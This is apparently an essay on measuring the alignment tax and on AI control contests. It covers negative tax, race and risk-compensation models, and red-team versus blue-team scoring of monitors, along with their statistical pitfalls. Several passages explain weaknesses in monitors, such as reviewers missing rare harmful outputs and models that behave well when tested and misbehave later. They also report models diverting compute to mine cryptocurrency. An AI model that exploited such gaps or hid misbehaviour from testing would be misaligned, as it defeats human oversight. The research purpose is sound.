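InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on standard tests, but the contractors who rated its answers preferred the largest version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The tests were a poor guide to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

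When alignment makes a model more useful like this, the tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the company AE Studio, argues that researchers should look for more such methods. LessWrong's best case is a tax of zero, but AE Studio thinks a negative tax would be better, because even a company that didn't care about safety would have to adopt the method to keep up. The essay's main example is training with human feedback, which all the leading labs use. GPT-4 after this training is far more useful and far more aligned than the pretrained GPT-4.

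Several readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that the later training of GPT-4 taught the model both to answer people's questions and to avoid giving dangerous answers. Learning to answer questions made the model more useful and arguably more dangerous, while learning to avoid dangerous answers probably made it slightly less useful. Comparing the finished model with the raw one combines the large gain in usefulness with the small loss.

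The choice of reference model can decide whether the alignment tax is positive or negative, even when the finished model is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raw model completes 30 of 100 office tasks. It completes 90 after training that only makes it helpful, and 87 after training that also makes it refuse dangerous requests, because it wrongly refuses three harmless ones. The finished model completes 57 more tasks than the raw model, so the tax is negative if the raw model is the reference. It completes 3 fewer than the helpful-only model, so the tax is positive if the helpful-only model is the reference.

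The better reference is the model the developer would otherwise have released. A company deciding whether to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests would be unlikely to sell the raw model instead, so it should use the helpful-only model and count a loss of 3 tasks. The raw model is the right reference for deciding whether to train on human feedback at all. Leike similarly notes that customers' preference for InstructGPT over the raw model doesn't account for content restrictions, which may add their own tax.

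Whether an alignment measure counts as a cost or a gain can also depend on the period over which profits are measured. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax as an investment that a company expects to help with alignment but to reduce its profits over the next 3 to 12 months, and calls the opposite an "alignment windfall". By this definition, a measure expected to lose money this year but earn back three times as much in five years is still a tax.

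Another reader of AE Studio's essay raised a more serious objection. Alignment research might make AI more useful on average even though the easiest safe version of a very powerful AI remains much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. A negative tax on today's methods would then be poor evidence that safety will add little difficulty when it matters most. AE Studio agreed that a negative tax now doesn't imply a low one later. It argues for methods so useful that developers would choose them over dangerous alternatives, and human feedback is at best an early and imperfect example.

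### Costs paid once and costs paid at every use

Strictly speaking, a control protocol has no alignment tax, because it doesn't change the model. But its costs can still be counted alongside those of training. A developer incurs much of the cost of an alignment measure once, before release, and can then use the trained model as often as it likes, whereas a control protocol adds a cost each time the system does a task.

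Suppose, with invented figures, that an alignment measure costs $10 million to develop and a control protocol adds one cent to the cost of each task. Their total costs are equal after a billion tasks. A popular assistant that handles 100 million tasks a day would reach that number in ten days, while a research system that handles a million tasks a year would take a thousand years. Someone who looks only at the tax will therefore tend to favour alignment measures for mass-market products and control protocols for small amounts of important work.

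The difference is less clear in practice, because only the development tax is a one-off. If training leaves a model needing 10% more computing to do the same work, the developer pays for the extra computing on every task, just as it would for a monitor. Training must also be repeated for each new model, whereas some of a control protocol's software may carry over. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) distinguishes "once-and-done" safety problems from ongoing ones, and suggests that mixtures of the two are common across technology. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of sending messages over noisy lines, but they still make every message slightly longer.

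Developers can sometimes train a model once to avoid extra computing on every request. Askell and colleagues put 14 conversations in front of each request, which took up memory and computing every time. They then trained a model to respond as if the conversations were there, and left them out. This reduced quality slightly, as people who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual conversations about 53% of the time.

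One advantage of a recurring cost is that a developer can choose which tasks incur it. In the 2026 essay *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen argues that companies could reserve very expensive safeguards for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If safeguards make a task 100 times as expensive, and 0.1% of tasks need them, the total cost rises by only about 10%. Training affects everything a model does, although Gooen suggests that a company could also keep a separate, more thoroughly vetted model for the dangerous tasks.

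This works only if the company can tell which tasks are dangerous. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as developing new frontier models, and that companies can redesign other work so that the dangerous part is small, much as they give only a few employees access to the bank account. But the cost depends heavily on how well they identify and isolate the dangerous tasks. If a company had to cover 1% of tasks to be sure of catching the dangerous 0.1%, its costs would roughly double.

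## The view that the frontier is a poor guide to decisions

Reserving burdensome safeguards for a few dangerous tasks may make them practical, but they protect nobody until a company installs them, and that decision can depend on much besides the burden. Even a company that adopts a safeguard with a good score may then take more risk, or the score may have little to do with the danger. If so, researchers could spend years pushing the frontier outward without changing much.

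### Whom the company wants to satisfy

Shlegeris points out in his essay for Redwood Research that his safety–usefulness model fits only companies that answer to people with sound beliefs about safety. A company under pressure from anyone else will look for the easiest way to satisfy them, whether or not it improves safety. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important.

If the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought much about the problem, the company will do as little as it takes to calm them. Outside assessors have to defend their verdicts to an audience, so they concentrate on problems they can explain to it, and the company works on those problems. Legislators have to pick safeguards in advance and favour ones an inspector can check, while companies lobby to change the wording of the law.

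Suppose, with invented numbers, that two measures would each slow a company down by 5%. Changing its training methods would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and keeping a log of human approvals would cut it by 1 point. The training change dominates the log on a frontier chart. But an inspector can check the log in an afternoon, while checking the training would take months and access to the company's code. If a campaign for a law requiring the log has a 60% chance of success, and a campaign for the training change has a 10% chance, the log campaign cuts risk by 0.6 points on average and the training campaign by 0.3.

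In such cases Shlegeris would rank measures by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it takes to get the company to act. The loss of usefulness affects feasibility, but other things may matter more, such as how easy the request is to understand, which groups happen to like it and whether outsiders can verify it.

A law that only capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would make the frontier relevant to decisions again, because each company would look for the way to stay under the cap that gave up the least usefulness. Shlegeris doubts that any government will pass such a law with a realistic limit. The risks he expects companies to run would look insane to regulators, and a government that believed in them would do something much more drastic. If a company did show that its risk was below a legal limit, he would almost certainly suspect a mistake in the calculation before a problem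 with the limit.

This also affects the choice between control and alignment. Shlegeris has favoured control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment, which matters if the company isn't sincerely trying to make it work. The usual measures of safety and usefulness don't include that advantage.

Shlegeris argues from incentives, not from data on which safeguards companies have adopted under which kind of pressure. His argument also weakens the frontier more as a forecast than as a source of advice. The campaigners in the example still had to know that the log cuts risk by 1 point and the training change by 3, because without those figures they could easily win a law that doesn't reduce risk.

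### Races in which safer technology invites more risk

Some people drive faster when their cars have better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation, and it could also happen with AI. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which competitors trade safety for performance and a breakthrough in safety doesn't always make the world safer.

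The competitors' basic choice is easiest to see in a closely related model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each competitor divide its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat the others. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* gives the payoff for a model of this kind:

(chance of no disaster × share of the prize) − (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) − spending.

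A competitor with safety level *s* has probability *s*/(1 + *s*) of not causing a disaster. If any competitor causes one, nobody wins anything. Otherwise, each competitor's share of the prize is its performance divided by everyone's total performance.

In an invented example, two labs can each be careful (*s* = 9, performance 1) or hurried (*s* = 4, performance 2) for the same spending. The prize is worth 1, and each lab loses 0.5 if there is a disaster.

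| Lab A | Lab B | Chance of disaster | A's payoff before spending | B's payoff before spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 19% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hurried | Careful | 28% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Hurried | Hurried | 36% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A gets more by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry, and each ends up with less than half of what it would have had if both had been careful.

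If someone discovers how to make AI safer at every level of performance, each lab can keep its performance the same at lower risk, or build something more powerful at the old risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that the result depends on how much room the labs have to increase performance. If they are already building the most powerful systems they practically can, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so risk falls. If they have been holding back out of caution, competition can cancel the whole safety gain. Small safety discoveries then don't reduce risk, which starts to fall only when safety becomes easy enough to achieve that the labs reach the limit of performance.

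Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk could even rise in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

### A scenario with numbers

Risk rises more readily in a related model of two rival states, presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, from level 2 upwards, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. In this scenario, states have a 25% chance of moving up a level each round, and at level 3 they can deploy safely.

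The winner's payoff is 0. The loser's is −0.3, which represents the enmity between the two states, and a disaster is a loss of 1 for each. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table shows what happens as the powerful version becomes safer, with overall chances calculated from the model's assumptions. Where more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, it shows the safest.

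| Disaster risk of the powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | about 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the powerful version. | about 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can. | about 17% |

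Cutting the powerful version's disaster risk from 22% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely overall. This is because, when the states are level, sticking to the weaker version gives each of them an expected loss of about 0.22, partly from disasters and partly from losing the race. The powerful version almost always settles the race at once, so the expected loss for a state that uses it first is little more than its disaster risk. When that risk drops below about 20%, using the powerful version becomes the better choice.

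Once both states risk using the powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the chance of disaster. But even if it became almost as safe as the weaker version, the race would still end in disaster more than 5% of the time, compared with 4% when both states were too frightened to use it.

Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never increases the risk, but the effect of safer technology depends on the circumstances. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, so making it safer is more likely to help. The thresholds of 17% and 20% come from settings chosen to illustrate the model, so they are no guide to real weapons or real AI companies. The jumps are so sharp because the states in the model have only a few options. But a frontier chart would show the move from 22% to 16% as an improvement under any settings, because it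 is based on the assumption that people will keep using the technology in the same way.

Other race models include further factors that such a chart leaves out. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the danger depends on the number of firms as well as on technology. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how crowded the market is.

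### The dangerous valley

A company without competitors can also respond badly to a safety improvement, because other people bear much of the harm from an accident. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would earn $1 billion by deploying a system, and that its customers would gain another $1 billion. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The company will deploy the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society as a whole benefits on average only if it is below 4%. At 30%, the company does not deploy the system, and nobody is harmed. If alignment research lowers the chance to 10%, the company deploys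 it, and society loses $3 billion on average. If further research lowers the chance to 2%, society gains $1 billion on average.

Guest and colleagues recommend remedies outside the technology. A regulator with the power to license deployments could block the system until the chance of an accident was below 4%. Strong security could stop a more reckless group from stealing the system and deploying it first. With measures like these in place, they still expect public support for alignment research to be highly beneficial.

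*Notes on risk compensation* works out the effect for a single lab choosing how capable to make its AI. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is capability and *S* is the amount of safety work that others have done. If everyone survives, the lab gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much more it values life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, if *S* is greater than *k*.

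With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If the safety work doubles to 4, the lab chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. But if capability above 1 is of no use to the lab, the same doubling raises the chance of survival to 78%.

Aviation has probably been through both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly and so caused more accidents. Later improvements made flying much safer, since an airline gains little by flying recklessly.

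For AI, the size of this drawback depends on how much labs are holding back out of caution. One reader of the essay thought they were holding back little, and that the world might go on at nearly full speed until it met with either success or disaster, in which case safety work would have no such drawback. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but saw a good chance that restraint would grow as AI became more dangerous. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Stock-car racers seem to respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, while many studies of ordinary drivers have found little or no effect. Safety work is still useful, but a measured cut in risk probably overstates the final benefit wherever developers are holding back.

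### How much depends on political will

If a company's response matters this much, changing what companies and governments are willing to do may matter more than improving the options on the chart. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will, plus a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone makes an effort.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
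| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and no experiment could confirm them. If they are right, political will is extremely valuable. If Plan E were otherwise certain, a campaign that created a 5% chance of Plan A would lower the overall risk by 3.4 percentage points. To do as much good, a new technique would have to be put into use and reduce the risk under Plan E from 75% to 71.6%.

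Someone who likes the frontier could answer that the plans differ only in the size of their safety budgets. This is partly right, since a company that spends six months of its lead on safety gives up usefulness. But the budget also determines which techniques are worth inventing. A method that needs two years of careful work might be the best one available under Plan A and worthless under Plan C, which allows nine months at most. Under Plan D, the small team can't use the company's lead at all.

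Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, so he doesn't conclude that everyone should turn to politics. Under Plan D especially, almost the only techniques available are those that require little from the company. His plans therefore support measuring carefully how much usefulness each technique sacrifices, as long as researchers first decide which plan's circumstances they are measuring for.

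### The time it takes to withdraw a model

Another objection is that the frontier is only a proxy. Researchers can raise a safety score in a few months and publish the result, but the harm in a real incident also depends on how quickly a company responds when its safeguards detect a problem. Staff have to find out what happened and persuade their managers to act, and lawyers may want to review the decision. This could take weeks, during which the model may keep working.

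Suppose a company takes 5 days to notice that a model is hostile and another 21 days to withdraw it. If the model does the same amount of harm each day, halving the time to notice would prevent about 10% of the harm, while halving the time to withdraw it would prevent about 40%. A chart of safety against usefulness might show neither improvement, because a typical test ends when the safeguards catch the model or fail to.

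Critics who make this charge compare control with research into the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers in that field spent years improving a score for how accurately their tools reproduced a model's internal activity. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind changed direction because it had decided that better scores were not bringing it closer to making AI safe. Another worry is that control experiments concentrate on models already in use. In the same month, Alibaba reported that models had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training, without being told to. The company found and stopped this before release.

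Delay should be measured, but it doesn't replace the frontier. Total harm is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days. A safeguard that blocks half of the harmful actions therefore reduces harm as much as cutting the full 26 days to 13, and it works even if the company never notices that the model is hostile. The comparison with neural networks is a reason to check whether better scores are associated with less harm in practice, but it can't show that they aren't.

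### Marks and Ngo on whether alignment should have a score

Having no score can mislead researchers, as any score can. Sam Marks of Anthropic argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that alignment research suffers because nobody can say what would count as progress. Neural network designers know they want better predictions from the same computing power. Alignment researchers have no such measure, so they can't tell which approaches deserve more money, and newcomers defer to a few prominent people who disagree with each other.

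Marks proposes a score for alignment auditing, the part of the field that investigates models for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers would plant a problem in a model and have an AI agent look for it, with and without a new tool. If the agent finds the problem more often with the tool, the tool is an improvement. Researchers could test, for example, whether a new method for comparing two models helps the agent discover that training on insecure computer code has made a model behave badly in general. Marks thinks control is closer to having such a score, because its researchers can measure in standard tests how well they stop scheming models from causing harm.

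Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared with the old ones on a single scale. Physicists after Galileo couldn't have known which number to improve, so if they had picked one, they would have lost most of what came later. He thinks the alignment problem is serious because machine learning researchers have pursued better scores without understanding what they were building. He would prefer young researchers to be confused but trying to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than confidently improving a bad measure someone else designed.

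Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none and said he was defending one particular metric, which he had thought about for a long time. He also pointed out that Ngo's argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it involved a number. Solving a problem nobody else can is good evidence of insight. The physicists who built the atomic bomb showed they understood something about atoms by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

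Much then depends on whether planted problems resemble real ones. Marks himself thinks it would be scary if all the evidence came from planted problems. When he wrote, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and building it had taken an estimated 8 to 12 months of full-time work. One reader said that even if a method found the planted problem every time, they would not be persuaded that a new model was aligned because it passed the same audit. A real model might hide its goals in a way that nobody had thought to plant.

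Ngo's objection is strongest against using a score to steer a young science. It has less force against using one to choose between two safeguards when a company must install something and can't wait for a theory of artificial minds. In his reply to Marks, Shlegeris made a similar distinction between having a metric that guides research now and having one that people can use later, when they have a dangerous model. He thinks control has a large advantage over alignment for later use and a smaller one for guiding research now.

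Marks guessed that the reason is that control tests mostly measure what a model is able to do, so researchers could run them on a new model even if its design and training were quite different. This depends on whether control still works on models that capable. If it does, researchers can usefully spend the meantime improving safeguards, with today's tests as a stand-in for later ones, and improving the tests themselves. A new point on today's frontier might be out of date within a year, but a better way of measuring the frontier could still be useful when a company has to decide whether to switch off a dangerous model.

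## How a contest between two teams produces a safety score and a usefulness score

Control researchers measure safeguards by staging a contest. A blue team chooses the safeguards, and a red team plays the hostile model and tries to cause a stated harm despite them.

The organisers choose a set of tasks and define what counts as harm. The blue team then chooses its safeguards, which it can't change afterwards. The red team studies those safeguards and decides how the hostile model will behave. The organisers count how often that model causes harm. Finally, they put the same safeguards around a model that does its job honestly and measure how much work it finishes.

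In a hypothetical contest with 200 tasks, the hostile model causes harm on 10, so the safety score is 95%. The honest model finishes 190 tasks without safeguards and 171 with them, so the usefulness score is 90%. The two scores make one point on a frontier chart, although Redwood Research's definitions for control work require them to come from separate runs with different models.

The blue team has to use the same safeguards in both runs. In real use, nobody knows which kind of model they have, so a blue team that used strict safeguards for the safety run and relaxed ones for the usefulness run would be scoring a system that nobody could deploy.

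### Why the red team moves second

Airport police face a similar problem. Suppose they have one patrol for two equally important terminals, and an attack succeeds only at the unguarded one. If the attacker had to name a target first, the police would go there and the attack would always fail. If the police always guarded the same terminal and the attacker knew it, the attack would always succeed. If the police instead toss a coin each morning to choose the terminal, even an attacker who knows this method succeeds only half the time.

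Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a plan, which may include randomness, and the follower observes the plan and picks the best response. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this idea. One helps police at Los Angeles International Airport place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the other assigns US air marshals to flights. The airport has used its system since 2007, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016).

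The blue team moves first because a developer has to install safeguards before it finds out what the model will do. The red team then responds to those safeguards, so the safety score is a worst case. The table gives invented harm rates for two sets of safeguards against three red-team strategies.

| Safeguards | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
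| X | 1% | 2% | 24% | 9% | 24% |
| Y | 10% | 12% | 11% | 11% | 12% |

X looks better on average, but a red team that has studied X will use strategy 3 every time. The safety score is therefore 76% for X and 88% for Y. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is called minimax. Korzhyk and colleagues note that minimax and the leader–follower approach give the same answer in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The safety half of a control contest is zero-sum by design because the red team's only job is to lower the safety score.

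Real attackers may not know the defender's plan, and their aims are rarely the exact opposite of the defender's. Korzhyk and colleagues found that, in a class of games that includes the Los Angeles one, the best plan against an attacker who has watched the patrols is also a sound plan against one who hasn't. This often failed when the attacker could hit several targets at once, a case that more closely resembles a model working on thousands of tasks.

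Attackers also make mistakes. *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes experiments in which defenders did better when their plans allowed for imperfectly rational attackers, whether novices or security experts played the attackers. A worst-case score can therefore lead a developer to give up usefulness for protection against attacks that a clumsy model would never carry out. I still think the worst case is the better default, because a developer testing safeguards for a future model has little evidence about how clumsy it will be.

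### One checker, two settings

Many safeguards involve deciding which outputs look suspicious enough for a person to review. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on unclear evidence, sorts the possible results into four kinds: detecting a real target, missing one, raising a false alarm and correctly letting a harmless item pass (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*).

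In a control contest, the safety score depends on how many of the hostile model's harmful outputs the checker detects. The usefulness score depends on false alarms. When the model is honest, every alarm is false, and each one takes up a reviewer's time.

Here is an invented checker that gives each output a suspicion rating and flags everything above a threshold. A review takes ten minutes.

| Setting | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms per 10,000 honest outputs | Review time |
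| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checker | 0% | 0 | 0 hours |
| Higher threshold | 80% | 100 | about 17 hours |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 500 | about 83 hours |
| Review everything | 100% | 10,000 | about 1,667 hours |

If we plot the percentage of harmful outputs caught against hours of review, the two threshold settings are the points (17, 80) and (83, 95). Both are on the Pareto frontier because the first takes less review time and the second catches more harmful outputs. The first 17 hours add 80 points of safety, or nearly 5 points an hour. The next 67 hours add 15 points, or less than a quarter of a point an hour. The last row optimistically assumes that reviewers never miss anything.

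Changing the threshold only moves the developer along the frontier. Pushing the frontier outward requires a checker that is better at telling harmful outputs from honest ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from the threshold, as the distance between the average ratings of the two kinds of output. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance is about 3.2 standard deviations at the higher threshold and 3.3 at the lower, so the two settings could almost belong to the same checker. A checker that caught 95% of harmful outputs with 100 false alarms would need a distance of about 4, and it would dominate both settings.

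The best threshold depends on how common harmful outputs are and what each kind of mistake costs. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the lower threshold adds $4,000 in review costs for every 10,000 outputs. If a missed harmful output would cost $10 million, the extra review is worth the money when the chance that those 10,000 outputs include a harmful one exceeds about 1 in 375.

### How a weak red team or easy tasks distort the scores

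The safety score is a worst case only over the strategies the red team thought of. If the team missed a better one, the safeguards will look safer than they are.

This has happened before with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give wrong answers. Researchers spent years proposing such defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed that most published defences were incorrect, and they blame this largely on how hard it is to evaluate security. A year earlier, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had used stronger tests in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* to cut the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero.

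A red team's failure therefore means little unless someone has checked that the team is good. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, in which the same procedure is tried on a model already known to be capable of the harm. In a control contest, the natural equivalent would be to have the red team attack safeguards that the organisers know are inadequate.

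Kaur uses illustrative numbers to show why this check is not enough by itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are bad, and a red team succeeds 90% of the time against bad safeguards and 10% of the time against good ones. If the team makes one full attempt and fails, the chance that the safeguards are bad drops to 10%. But if the team succeeds 85% of the time against good safeguards instead of 10%, its failure was probably bad luck in either case, and the chance drops only to 40%. A reader who is given only the 90% figure can't tell which of these situations applies.

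A test can also overstate how well human reviewers would perform in real use. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report one, and don't get much worse at telling targets from other items. Laboratory tests typically put a target in half the images, whereas targets turn up in well under 1% of cancer scans and airport bags.

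If people reviewing flagged outputs missed harmful ones at the same rates, they would stop 74% of harmful outputs with the checker that catches 80%, in a test where harmful outputs are common, but only 56% in real use. The lower threshold might help less than expected, because it produces five times as many false alarms for each harmful output.

Easy tasks distort the usefulness score. If a company tests its safeguards on 100 easy tasks, the honest model might finish 98 without the safeguards and 97 with them, a loss of only one task. On 100 hard tasks, it might finish 60 without them and 45 with them, perhaps because unusual work sets off more false alarms. If half the company's real work is hard, the model would finish about 8 fewer tasks in every 100 with the safeguards.

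The remedy is to draw test tasks from real work, but standard tests often don't resemble it. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test requests were about three times as similar in wording to each other as they were to the real ones. This mismatch matters more for a usefulness test, which has to represent ordinary use, than for a set of harmful requests, which isn't supposed to.

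### Choosing the best of many settings

Blue teams usually try many thresholds and combinations of safeguards, then plot the best as a frontier. If they use the same tasks to choose the settings and to score them, the frontier will look better than it is, even if both teams are excellent and the tasks are realistic.

Suppose a blue team tests 20 settings on 100 harmful outputs each, and every setting has a true catch rate of 80%. By chance, some will catch a few more than 80 and others a few less. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 87 on average, so a team that reports its score will overstate its safety by about 7 percentage points. *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) calls this the "winner's curse" and notes that it affects whole frontiers as well as single winners.

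In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on programs that classify people as good or bad credit risks. They tried many settings at random and drew a frontier for two goals, which were to catch as many of the target cases as possible and to be right as often as possible when flagging one. They then rescored the chosen settings on new data. The table shows the area under the frontier for one type of program, where a larger area is better.

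| Settings tried | Area on the data used for choosing | Area on new data, pessimistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 |

Going from 200 settings to 500 made the frontier look better on the old data but worse on the new data by the pessimistic estimate, which counts the chosen settings that did worst on the new data. An optimistic estimate, which counts the ones that did best, rose slightly from 0.627 to 0.638 but was still below the original score. The danger is that a developer could pick a setting from the published frontier and find that another one beats it on both scales.

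The simplest remedy is to choose settings on one set of tasks and score them on another. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes methods with a formal guarantee. The developer sets the highest risk it will accept and keeps only the settings for which the data give strong evidence that the risk is within that limit. The evidence must be stronger when there are more candidate settings.

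A red team can also make safeguards look less safe than they are. If it tries 20 strategies on the same small set of tasks and reports the most damaging one, part of that strategy's success may be luck. Testing the strategy again on new tasks would correct for this, but it wouldn't reveal strategies the team never tried.

### What 300 clean trials can show

A contest may end with no harm at all, and it is tempting to conclude that the safeguards never fail. The calculation of what it really shows is short. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

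*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, the limit is 0.00994, or about 1%, and can be approximated as 3/*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no patient had a bad reaction.

A 1% limit on the failure rate might be reassuring if a hostile model would get only one chance to do harm. But if it got 100 independent chances and the safeguards failed 1% of the time, it would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials, since safeguards that fail once in 1,000 trials would still pass 300 in a row 74% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 to the same standard takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes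 about 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve in a contest. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one in light of the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh random start, with nothing carried over. By that standard, 300 trials would be 300 separate campaigns. But one campaign by a skilled team can be far more informative than one standard test question. In Kaur's example, a single failed campaign by the team with success rates of 90% and 10% is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean questions from a test that rarely finds harm.

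The 1% applies only to the behaviour the red team tried, on tasks like those in the test, however many trials there are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by estimating the chance that the next output will contain a previously unseen kind of failure. It builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist observes will belong to a new species. If the naturalist has observed 300 animals and seen six species only once, that chance is about 6 in 300, or 2%.

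Their version gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the limit is low enough. With an ordinary 95% limit, repeated checking would raise the chance of stopping too early. But their version depends on a known relationship between the test cases and real use. A scheming model could break that relationship by behaving well during testing and misbehaving in a new way later. This is why control researchers have a red team play the hostile model instead of waiting for a real one to show signs of hostility.

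Control research has reported safety gains with a modest loss of usefulness in test settings. To rely on such results when releasing a dangerous model, a developer would need a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough to use. Among other things, the developer would have to show that the red team was at least as capable as the model it stood in for. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that researchers have proposed a structure for a control-based safety case, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete one.

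## What alignment training costs in current experiments

Researchers can measure how much alignment training reduces a model's usefulness by testing the model with and without the training, and they don't need a red team. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 still find a reduction, called an alignment tax, but it ranges from about 1 point out of 100 to more than 30. The range is partly due to how researchers trained the models and partly to what they compared and counted.

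### Refusals that damage reasoning

The largest losses are in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had made it much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. To make it safer, they trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

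The experiment used two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal, while SafeChain answers begin with a long chain of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME24) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Maths problems (MATH500) | Harmful answers |
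| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, the reference model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
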